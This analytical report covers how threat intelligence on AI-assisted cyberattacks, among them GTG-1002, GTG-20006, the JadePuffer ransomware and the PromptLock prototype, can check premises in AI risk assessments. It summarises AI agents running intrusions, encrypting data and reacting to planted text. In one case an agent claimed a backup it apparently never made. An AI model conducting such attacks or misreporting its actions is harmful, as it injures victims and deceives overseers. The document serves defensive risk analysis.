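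Reorganising a catalogue also changes its counts. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Anthropic found that banned users sought help across all 14 tactics in the old version, but the same accounts might cover 15 under the new one. Reorganisation can also lower the number of techniques. In the same release, MITRE refiled nine techniques for attacking industrial equipment as sub-techniques of broader ones, so they lost their separate entries.

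Contributors' interests affect what MITRE adds. Its September 2025 release of ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents. MITRE developed the agent techniques with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and counts 14 such techniques as joint work. Many were already in Zenity's own attack catalogue, and Zenity benefits when a respected public catalogue lists the threats it specialises in. The techniques may all work as described, but the batch reflects Zenity's research at least as much as attackers' activity.

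The same is true of some case studies. Cato Networks and HiddenLayer, another security company, took part in Secure AI in 2024 and later supplied exercises. In HiddenLayer's exercise, from February 2026, a web page took control of an AI agent called OpenClaw. An exercise like this is good evidence of a weakness in the product, but it does not show how many criminals exploit it.

### GTG-1002's technique profile

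Guru and colleagues matched GTG-1002's behaviour to version 18 of ATT&CK and found 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score, but dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles. Ranking actors by number of techniques would have put GTG-1002 below several that Anthropic considered low risk.

A list of techniques shows which steps an attacker took, but not how fast they went or who decided on each one. Suppose two groups use the same 12 techniques and so have the same technique profile. In the first group, a person asks a chatbot for a script at every step, runs it and decides what to do next, and the attack on one company takes three weeks. In the second, an agent takes all 12 steps against 20 companies in a weekend.

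MITRE's existing categories fit GTG-1002 awkwardly. MITRE used the technique Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence to record that the attackers got access to Claude Code, but the same label could apply to any criminal who opens a chatbot account. It filed the servers the attackers used to coordinate Claude's tools under Compromise Infrastructure: Server, a category meant for taking over other people's machines.

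Every observation in Anthropic's study of banned accounts fits an existing ATT&CK category. This is weak evidence about whether the attackers did anything new, because the study recorded behaviour by ATT&CK identifier and so could not count behaviour without one.

MITRE's list for the campaign has 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and Anthropic's has 30. MITRE's list lacks three that Guru and colleagues name: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting flaws in remote services, and packaging stolen data. The first two are forms of lateral movement. Lateral movement appears in MITRE's summary of the campaign, but none of the 26 listed techniques belongs to that tactic. Someone using these lists to test premise B, about attackers using models inside networks, could miss one of the best-known examples.

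The lists probably differ because Anthropic had the attackers' conversations with Claude, while MITRE had to work from what Anthropic published. All 26 techniques in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, MITRE's data file for the same entry, cite Anthropic's November 2025 report. An assessor who found the campaign in both Anthropic's and MITRE's lists would still have only one source for it.

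### Categories for autonomous operation

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that apply across the existing tactics. These would cover an agent that runs a whole attack, picks its own targets or changes course without asking a person. In June 2026, Anthropic and MITRE were discussing how ATT&CK could change.

A reasonable argument for leaving such categories out is that ATT&CK classifies behaviour, not tools. PT Security's *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. Blocking stolen passwords, for example, works against both human attackers and AI agents. But risk assessors need to know about speed and cost, which help determine how many attacks a small group can carry out.

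If only the AI developer could tell that an agent was in charge of an attack, the new categories would depend on developers' own accounts. But *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns, tracked for the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. If such traces prove reliable, victims and the investigators they hire could also help identify these attacks.

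MITRE has added several AI-related entries since version 18. According to Hermes Codex, the April release added one technique for using public AI services to research targets and another for generating content, as well as the GTG-1002 campaign. Guru and colleagues published their complaint five weeks later, but the additions don't resolve it, because an attacker can use an ordinary chatbot for both techniques.

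The October release added a net nine techniques and sub-techniques. Rees also counts nine additions in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* and singles out prompt injection. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describes the new material as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and adds a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Its summary of the main changes does not mention a category for an agent that directs an entire operation.

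Another MITRE tool, Attack Flow, may help with part of the problem by connecting the evidence from an incident into a sequence that shows how one step led to another. But an investigator would probably still need the attacker's prompts or similar records to show whether a person or an agent chose each step.

### Uses and limits for risk premises

The catalogues are most useful for making a premise precise. Premise B, for example, depends on what counts as using a model inside a network. If the premise lists the ATT&CK techniques that count, two developers can at least look for the same behaviour. The premise should also name the version of ATT&CK, since a later release may split or move those techniques.

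A catalogue can also help refute a safety argument's assumption that no attacker has ever used a certain technique against a real AI system. One sound case behind a Realized label is enough to disprove it. The assessor should read the case first, because a label on a broad technique may rest on a different version from the one the argument rules out.

Neither catalogue can provide the rates needed for premises about frequency. One real incident is enough for a Realized label, and further incidents do not change it. Counting campaigns does not give a rate either. GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach would make up 3.5 per cent of the 57 campaigns now in Enterprise ATT&CK, but MITRE chooses which campaigns to include, and investigators may not know that AI played a part in some of the others.

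Technique entries don't measure uplift either, so the catalogues provide limited evidence on premise A, which concerns attackers without professional skill. A list of techniques could show that an intrusion had several stages, but the assessor would need other evidence that the attacker was an amateur and couldn't have carried it out without AI.

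## Checking developers' reports against other evidence

A developer can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but often not what happened to the victim. Other people see different parts of the crime. Victims and the investigators they hire have the damaged computers, security companies collect malware, criminals advertise what they have stolen, and some researchers run decoy systems that record anyone who breaks in. These sources can reveal attackers who use private models, whom developers can't see, but they often don't show whether an attacker used AI.

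### What victims report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines Verizon's own cases with records from police, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry groups. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who should not have had it. The previous edition had 12,195 breaches, but the contributors change every year, so the rise of about 80 per cent may be weak evidence that more breaches occurred.

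Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into breached systems, at 31 per cent, and that AI was shortening attacks from months to hours. Investigators can often work out from a victim's systems how an intruder entered. To show that AI made the attack faster, they would also need to know what tools the intruder used, which they can seldom learn from those systems.

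Complaints to the authorities can reveal scams that neither a developer nor a company like Mandiant would see, since fraud victims rarely hire investigators. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that Americans filed about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400, or 6 per cent, mentioned AI. However, someone who spent weeks messaging a fake investor may never learn that a model wrote the replies. Older survey research also suggests that fewer than 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The 6 per cent therefore measures how often people who complain suspect AI, which could be far from how often fraudsters use it.

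### GTG-20006 and CaptiveCrunch

A developer and a security company rarely publish separate accounts of the same operation, but they did for GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) had described how the group reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, and named the campaign CaptiveCrunch. The attackers redirected guests' internet traffic through their own servers and showed them fake updates or repair instructions that installed spying software. They also tricked some guests into approving the attackers' login on a real Microsoft page.

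| | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to hotel Wi-Fi | Widespread compromises in several countries, with the original way in still under investigation | At least three hotel Wi-Fi vendors, through compromised administrator accounts |
| Malware | Detailed analysis of Windows malware and the operators' control panel, and signs of an Android version | Names of Windows, Android and iPhone tools |
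| Use of AI | Support for "a significant portion" of the operations | Agents that rebuilt malware, ran phishing and sorted stolen data |
| Attribution | Part of Midnight Blizzard, based on shared methods and similar victims | "Consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard |

The two accounts fit together well. Microsoft noticed that the affected networks used similar equipment and suspected that the attackers had got into a service that many venues share. Anthropic then reported that the attackers had compromised the vendors. Smaller details match too. Both companies describe malware that stops a computer from receiving new virus definitions, and the name CloudSync appears both on the control panel Microsoft examined and in Anthropic's list of malware. The operation therefore very likely happened, and worked much as both companies describe.

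The evidence for AI's role relies more on Anthropic. Microsoft found explanatory comments in one program that suggested a model had helped write it, and saw the attackers change another program rapidly. But a team of programmers could also produce new versions quickly, and only Anthropic could see that AI agents were rebuilding the malware.

Anthropic could also see plans that had not yet produced victims. Its count of more than 20 targeted organisations includes some that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which wrongly implies that all of them were victims. An assessor who cited this article as a second source would repeat that error and gain no new evidence.

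The two companies' accounts are also not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on what they told it. Anthropic published six weeks later and refers to Microsoft's report. Microsoft gives its own technical reasons for its attribution, but Anthropic mostly notes that its findings fit what others have said, so the two accounts are closer to one attribution than two.

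Sources may disagree about who was responsible. CPO Magazine reports that the security company ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an earlier Forest Blizzard operation but still named Midnight Blizzard, which belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Which Russian service was involved does not matter for a premise about whether skilled state groups use AI agents.

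### When two reports share one source

Suppose an assessor thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that a supporting report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 94 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

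Verizon's 2026 report makes this mistake easy because it contains both kinds of evidence. Its breach records come from victims and investigators, but its findings on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic's data on 793 actors. Guru and colleagues describe this arrangement as a partnership. According to TechTarget, Verizon found that less than 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, which suggests that attackers mostly use AI to automate familiar methods. This may well be right, but it can't confirm Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, because the data come from largely the same accounts and so have the same selection bias.

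Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's summary of Anthropic's data, along with reports from IBM and a financial industry group, to support their assumption that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector now involve some AI. A reader might count Anthropic, Verizon, and Mengesha and colleagues as three separate sources for the same conclusion. The reports from IBM and the industry group may provide separate support, but the data on the 793 actors should count as only one source.

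### PromptLock

Security companies can examine malware without help from an AI developer, and they can detect programs that use open-weight models. But the files they examine may not show who wrote them or why.

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. (Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.) As it ran, PromptLock used a freely available model to write malicious scripts and select which files to copy or encrypt. ESET had found early versions on VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files.

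NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, had built it with colleagues to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. The team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and ESET found it without knowing where it came from.

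ESET described the code accurately. From the start, it called PromptLock a proof of concept and noted that a function for destroying files was inactive. The announcement was misleading mainly because it presented the program as a sign of what criminals were doing. At least one clue suggested otherwise. The instructions to the model included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Bitcoin's creator, which a criminal would be unlikely to use to collect a ransom.

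PromptLock shows that such ransomware can be built. It doesn't refute a premise that no criminal has used such ransomware, because that would require evidence of a real attack, such as a victim. The OECD's public incident database still has an entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry makes clear that the prototype caused no harm, but anyone who only counted entries about AI ransomware would include it.

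### JadePuffer

In July 2026, a security company again announced a first in AI ransomware, this time with a record of an attack. Sysdig's report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), describes an operation that the company believes a language model ran from beginning to end. The attacker used a known flaw to enter a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and then attacked a separate company database, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

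Sysdig could not see the attacker's conversations with a model, so it had to infer AI's role from more than 600 pieces of code the attacker sent. The code was full of comments explaining each step, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have copied it from a chatbot and run it.

The speed of the attack is better evidence that an agent was in control. When a login failed, the attacker worked out the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. An ordinary script can retry a failed step, but it can fix a particular fault only if someone programmed it to. The attacker also reacted to text that someone had planted on the target, and Clark says the reaction makes sense only if the attacker had understood the text. He does not say what the text was or what the attacker did, so this claim is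 harder to assess.

Clark admits that his fourth piece of evidence is ambiguous. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is a standard example in technical documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet, and the operator may control it.

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the password for the second server. A person may have supplied it. The agent claimed in its code to have backed up the victim's data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. A developer with the conversation logs could probably determine what the instructions were and where the password came from, but Sysdig does not identify the model.

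Other security companies were more cautious about calling the attack autonomous. Securonix accepts that a model carried out much of it but writes that the evidence does not rule out a human role in choosing the target or setting up the servers. According to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), the security company NCC Group says that people did both. Researchers who cite the case can leave out these doubts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls JadePuffer the first documented ransomware operation "performed entirely by an LLM".

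JadePuffer comes close to refuting premise A, that an attacker without professional skill cannot complete a multi-stage intrusion with AI help. The intrusion clearly had several stages. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the operator looked unskilled, partly because nobody had kept the decryption key. But the missing key may have been the model's mistake, and it is weak evidence of what the operator could do alone.

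Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that an attacker using the same contact address then returned to the same server with ransomware designed to destroy AI models and training data. This program handled its encryption keys properly and looked professionally made. The operator may have been skilled all along, used a better model or bought the program from somebody else. Premise A now looks doubtful, but the case doesn't establish enough about the operator to refute it.

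### Decoys

The JadePuffer evidence may come partly from a decoy. Clark mentions "planted" text and says that a stolen file landed inside a "jail" (an isolated environment). The entry server was also still vulnerable when the attacker returned. These details suggest that Sysdig was using that server to observe attackers, though Clark does not say so. He describes the database, however, as a real company's production system.

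A decoy, often called a honeypot, is a computer that looks useful and poorly protected but has no legitimate users. Almost anyone who breaks in is an attacker, and the owner can record everything they do. Researchers can add text that an ordinary script would ignore but a language model might act on. Decoys work whichever model the attacker uses, and researchers don't have to wait for a victim to notice the attack.

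A large set of decoys could also provide a count of AI-run attacks alongside all other attacks, which case reports lack. But when AI agents are rare, even a good test for them produces many false alarms. Suppose 50,000 intruders enter the decoys and 20 are AI agents. A test that catches 80 per cent of the agents finds 16. If it also wrongly flags one ordinary script in 1,000, it adds about 50 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flagged intruders are agents.

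Combining tests helps a great deal. Suppose a second test, which measures how quickly an intruder corrects mistakes, catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags one script in 100. If the two tests make errors independently, both would flag about 13 agents and fewer than one script. Sysdig's use of several signs was therefore sensible, although the signs in one attack are unlikely to be completely independent.

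Decoys mostly attract people who scan the internet for any weak system. GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, so it would have had little reason to visit a random server. A count from decoys could therefore show that opportunistic attackers are using more AI agents, but it would be poor evidence about spies' use of them.

### What criminals advertise

Criminal forums and markets can reveal people who never use a commercial model. Mengesha and colleagues cite Google's finding that an underground market for AI attack tools emerged in 2025. An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects demand, but sellers have reason to exaggerate, and an advertisement isn't evidence that the tool works or that anyone has used it.

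Reports of stolen data are easier to check. One suspected ShinyHunters data thief in Anthropic's September report sold stolen payment cards through an online shop that advertised on a messaging app. Another group put stolen data on a public website to pressure a victim. An outside investigator who found the shop or the website could test Anthropic's account of the theft by comparing the data with the victims' records, but the data would not show how much of the work AI had done.

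Ransomware gangs often publish their victims' names to make them pay. Campus Technology reports that NCC Group recorded 894 such listings in July 2026, up 22 per cent from June and the most in any month of the year so far. The listings don't record how the attacks were done, so they don't show whether AI contributed to the rise, even though it came in the same month as the JadePuffer reports. The count probably leaves out JadePuffer, since Clark found no site where the operator named victims. It may also leave out victims who paid quickly.

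### Estimating harm and exposure

Public incident databases share the biases of the news stories they mostly rely on. The AI Incident Database, which is built from volunteers' submissions, had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The OECD's automated monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD groups news articles over a four-day period, so a later article about an old case can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbots linked to self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

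They solve this by treating the counts in such databases as minimums and estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a precise question, such as how many crashes self-driving cars have per million miles in a year. The question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and sees which grew faster.

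Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence to place in the result. A trend is "mitigating" if exposure is growing while harm per unit of exposure falls, and "escalating" if both are growing. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if neither is getting worse.

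The method works well for American self-driving cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell by roughly 40 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty in all four figures, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of a mitigating trend at 91 per cent.

The chatbot case is less certain. They estimate that harmful responses in American conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the probability of a mitigating trend is only 59 per cent. A trend can be called mitigating even when total harm rises, as it did here.

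They then asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks each year. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. In Verizon's data, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records did not give the company's size, so the fall at large companies may not be real.

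No source recorded how much AI contributed to these breaches. Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI by the attacker, however small. Exposure was also hard to estimate, because it should include failed attacks, which companies have little reason to report. The researchers estimated that between 1,500 and 2,500 companies were large enough to count, but they could not estimate how often those companies were attacked.

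They therefore declined to estimate a rate. They think that both AI-enabled attacks and attacks in general probably increased, but they could not tell whether an attack had become more or less likely to cause a breach. Declining was better than giving a rate based on guesses, and it also made clear which data are missing. They suggest that government authorities, which receive breach reports directly from financial companies, may already have enough data to answer the question. The reports would have to record AI's role, and investigators would have to separate attacks in which AI wrote a message from those in which it wrote code or ran the intrusion.

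## How risk assessments use the reports and how to revise a premise

Several published risk assessments already depend on threat reports. Some quote the reports directly, while others draw on them only through the choice of attacks to study or the opinions of experts who have read them.

### Evidence about trends

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on AI risks, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its section on cyberattacks has a table of four kinds of threat: phishing and deepfakes, influence operations, theft of data and passwords, and the development of attacks. For each, it gives the recent trend, evidence that attackers use AI, and a judgement of how much AI contributed.

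Much of the evidence of AI use is quoted from threat reports. The row on theft, for example, includes a finding that one actor "relied heavily on Claude" to write malware. This is good evidence that some attackers use AI, but it can't show that AI caused a trend. The same row includes a 92.7 per cent increase in the amount of data taken by ten major ransomware families. Nothing connects that increase to the actor who used Claude, and Bengio and colleagues judge AI's contribution to be limited.

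They acknowledge the general problem that such sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", meaning attributing a trend to AI, not identifying who was behind an attack.

They are more confident that AI contributed to phishing (very likely) and influence operations (likely), partly because several sources report multiple actors using AI. But the number of such reports depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's 2026 reports are mostly about propaganda and scams, so a count of sources would now be higher for those categories even if AI had changed hacking just as much.

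Readers could also draw two different conclusions from the section. Its key points say it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, but the main text says AI is contributing to increases in speed and scale. The more cautious statement in the key points fits the evidence in the table better.

### Choosing which attacks to test

Google DeepMind used records of misuse to decide which cyberattacks its tests should cover. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They combined these with Mandiant's records of break-ins and a public database of major incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then looked for the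 stages of each attack that required the most time, money or expertise, because making one of these easier would help attackers more than speeding up a stage that was already easy.

The resulting test had 50 challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them. It did best at avoiding detection, succeeding 40 per cent of the time, and worst at exploiting software flaws, at about 6 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models of that period mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. That finding is too old to be much evidence about current models, but the way they chose the attacks is still relevant.

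The Gemini records cover known state-linked groups, so they leave out ordinary criminals, groups that Google had not identified and anyone who used a different company's model. Many of the 12,000 records may also never have led to an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues in one place describe the records as AI involvement in "cyber incidents", but their examples include looking up published software flaws and inventing company profiles.

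Selection can also affect the results through weighting. Rodriguez and colleagues gave techniques more weight if attackers had used AI for them more often. Suppose an assessor combined just two of Gemini's scores, 40 per cent for avoiding detection and 6.25 per cent for exploiting flaws. The combined score would be 13 per cent if avoiding detection got a fifth of the weight and 33 per cent if it got four fifths. Weights from old records could be especially misleading, because attackers had little reason to keep asking for help with things that earlier models did badly, and a better model might change those things most.

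### Estimating how many attackers there are

A quantitative risk estimate needs the number of people who will attempt an attack, which threat reports can't supply. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how much depends on it. In their example, a developer argues that its safeguards make misuse by novices too slow and difficult to be worth the effort. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The yearly risk is

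*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* with its model available and again without it, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. Safeguards reduce this difference by making attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success.

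Testers can measure how long it takes to bypass the safeguards, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time that attackers will invest. Clymer and colleagues do not name threat reports as an input, so the reports could influence the result only through what the experts have read.

Suppose the experts expect 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage from each success, and the model raises the average chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. The added risk is $20 million a year, which is acceptable if the limit is $30 million. If the experts have heard of only half the attempts, the true figure is $40 million, which exceeds the limit even though every test of the safeguards was accurate. Relying on published cases can also make the estimate too high. These cases tend to be elaborate, so experts may think attackers are more patient than they are and therefore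 underestimate how many people the safeguards deter.

Threat reports are more useful for checking the structure of this argument. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices need at least two weeks to succeed and that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, the risk passes the limit three months after the safeguards fail completely. Those timings would not fit the data thief in Anthropic's September 2026 report, who took control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution for attacks this fast.

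*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage for nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of these, a ransomware attack on a small company, and could revise them after a discussion. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. A probability can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

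Most of their data on attacks without AI come from a period before attackers used AI widely. The experts used models' test scores to estimate how much AI adds. Misuse reports therefore had little direct effect on the numbers, but they affected which attacks the study included. Murray and colleagues started from the seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues had chosen, though they changed the list considerably after consulting experts. They also removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure. That exclusion comes close to assuming premise A, that an attacker without professional skill cannot complete a multi-stage intrusion with AI help. If A is false, the excluded combination may need to be restored, because a risk model can't show a growing risk in a scenario it leaves out.

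Murray and colleagues used a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a model's cyber risk has become intolerable. The networks would combine threat intelligence with test results, historical data and expert opinion. The paper warns that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products, and recommends combining different kinds of sources.

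Two reports from the same developer may also measure different things. In their phishing example, Jackson and colleagues contrast a 2023 Google report, which found limited criminal use of generative AI, with one from January 2025, which found state-linked groups using it for many tasks. Attackers probably used AI more by 2025, but as Jackson and colleagues note, the 2023 report was a general survey, while the later one examined Gemini. Google would have found more uses once it looked at its own model's records, even if attackers' behavior had not changed. A network that treated the two reports as measurements of the same thing would overestimate the growth in attackers' use of AI.

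Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether a network would have predicted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign from earlier data. This would be a weak test because they cite the campaign as a reason for building better models, and people who already know about a case may choose variables that make it look predictable. JadePuffer, the suspected AI-run ransomware attack that Sysdig reported in July 2026, would be a fairer test for a network finished that January.

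### Developers' own risk reports

Developers could use their threat intelligence to check the premises in their own risk assessments, but they can also count it as a safeguard. A risk report that Anthropic published in early 2026 lists threat intelligence among its mitigations for chemical and biological weapons, along with access controls and a bug bounty programme. Investigators reduce the risk by catching people, but catching them does not show whether the company's assumptions about them are correct.

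Anthropic's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5 states its conclusions in terms of the model's capabilities. It treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones, and judges that it poses no more risk in this area than Mythos 5. Such a judgement also depends on assumptions about who might use those capabilities. A developer could show how known cases bear on its judgement by listing those that support or contradict each assumption.

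### Steps for revising a premise

An assessor can use a new threat report to revise a premise in seven steps:

1. State the premise so that a report could contradict it. Specify the attacker, the help they have and what counts as success.
2. Decide whether it is an existence, frequency or absence premise, because that determines what evidence could overturn it.
3. Grade the evidence for the particular claim that matters, not for the report as a whole.
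4. Trace the evidence to its origin, such as a developer's logs or a victim's server, and check whether earlier evidence came from the same place.
5. Allow for selection by asking how likely such a report would be to appear even if the premise were true.
6. Update the probability of the premise, and change the safety argument if the premise can no longer support it.
7. Write down what evidence would reverse the change.

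It is best to finish steps 1 and 2 before reading the report. Otherwise it is tempting to interpret a vague premise in whatever way fits the report's findings.

### Premise A and the September 2026 cases

A single intrusion completed with AI help by an attacker below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice would refute premise A. Three cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report come close to this.

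| Case | What the attackers achieved | Signs of skill | Signs of limited skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Broke into several companies and took more than a terabyte of data from one | Anthropic calls them "advanced threat actors" | Often relied on AI to make sense of the networks they entered |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Built a scanner to find exposed access keys | Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI helping low-level hacktivists |
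| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Took student data from an education company and entered a retailer's systems | One member had worked as an intern at a security company | Two members were undergraduates |

In all three cases, the attackers completed multi-stage intrusions with AI's help. Whether the cases refute A therefore depends on the attackers' skill, which Anthropic's records show least clearly.

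The ShinyHunters case mostly shows capable people working faster. Anthropic cites it to support its headline that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but it also calls these attackers "advanced", which undercuts the point. One of them claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that they had attacked. If true, this suggests some skill, although AI may have found the flaws. Anthropic adds that operators often left the details of each network to the AI, but this doesn't mean they were amateurs, because professional intruders also meet unfamiliar systems.

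The hacktivist is a better candidate. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. They stole about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. At least four of the break-ins used a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and Claude helped write and debug the code that exploited it.

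Anthropic doesn't say what training or work experience the hacktivist had. The campaign ran entirely on stolen access keys, and the hacktivist had built a program to find such keys. If they wrote it before they could use Claude, they could already program fairly well. But they may have had help from another model or got their first key some other way. Being able to program also wouldn't show that they knew much about breaking into networks.

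The students in Changsha were closer to professionals than the word "students" suggests. They were studying computing and communications, and the former intern was interviewing for a job in offensive security, which puts at least one of them close to the apprentice level. Anthropic also describes other operators besides the two it identified as undergraduates, so the students may have had experienced colleagues.

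Jackson and colleagues mention a case that would count more directly against A. They write that the criminal who extorted 17 organisations with Claude's help in 2025 had "limited technical skills". But their account comes from Anthropic's report, so it isn't a second source. They also say the criminal worked in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, which a complete beginner would be less likely to use.

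None of these cases refutes A, but the hacktivist case probably refutes a similar premise, that only a team can attack dozens of organisations in one campaign. Anthropic describes the hacktivist as one person, though this is harder to confirm when someone uses other people's keys. If a safety argument uses A to show that few people can do serious damage, losing the premise about teams may matter as much as losing A would. A few skilled people who can each do the work of a team could cause a lot more harm, even if amateurs still can't break in.

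The meaning of "skill" also needs to be defined. Anthropic concludes from its study of banned accounts that "orchestration", meaning how actors organise AI agents to carry out an attack, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. It contrasts this with technical skill. Organising agents may itself take expertise, but several operations in the September report used attack frameworks that anyone can download, or software derived from them. An assessor should therefore say whether someone who only downloads and runs such a framework counts as unskilled.

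### Updating the probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that the premise is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the premise is true / chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent confident in a premise, or odds of 4 to 1. A report then appears that is six times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 4/6, or about 0.67, and the probability falls to 40 per cent. The table shows what a second report would do.

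| Second report | Odds afterwards | Probability that the premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally strong | 0.11 | 10% |
| Partly based on the same evidence, and adds a factor of only two | 0.33 | 25% |
| Repeats the same evidence | 0.67 | 40% |

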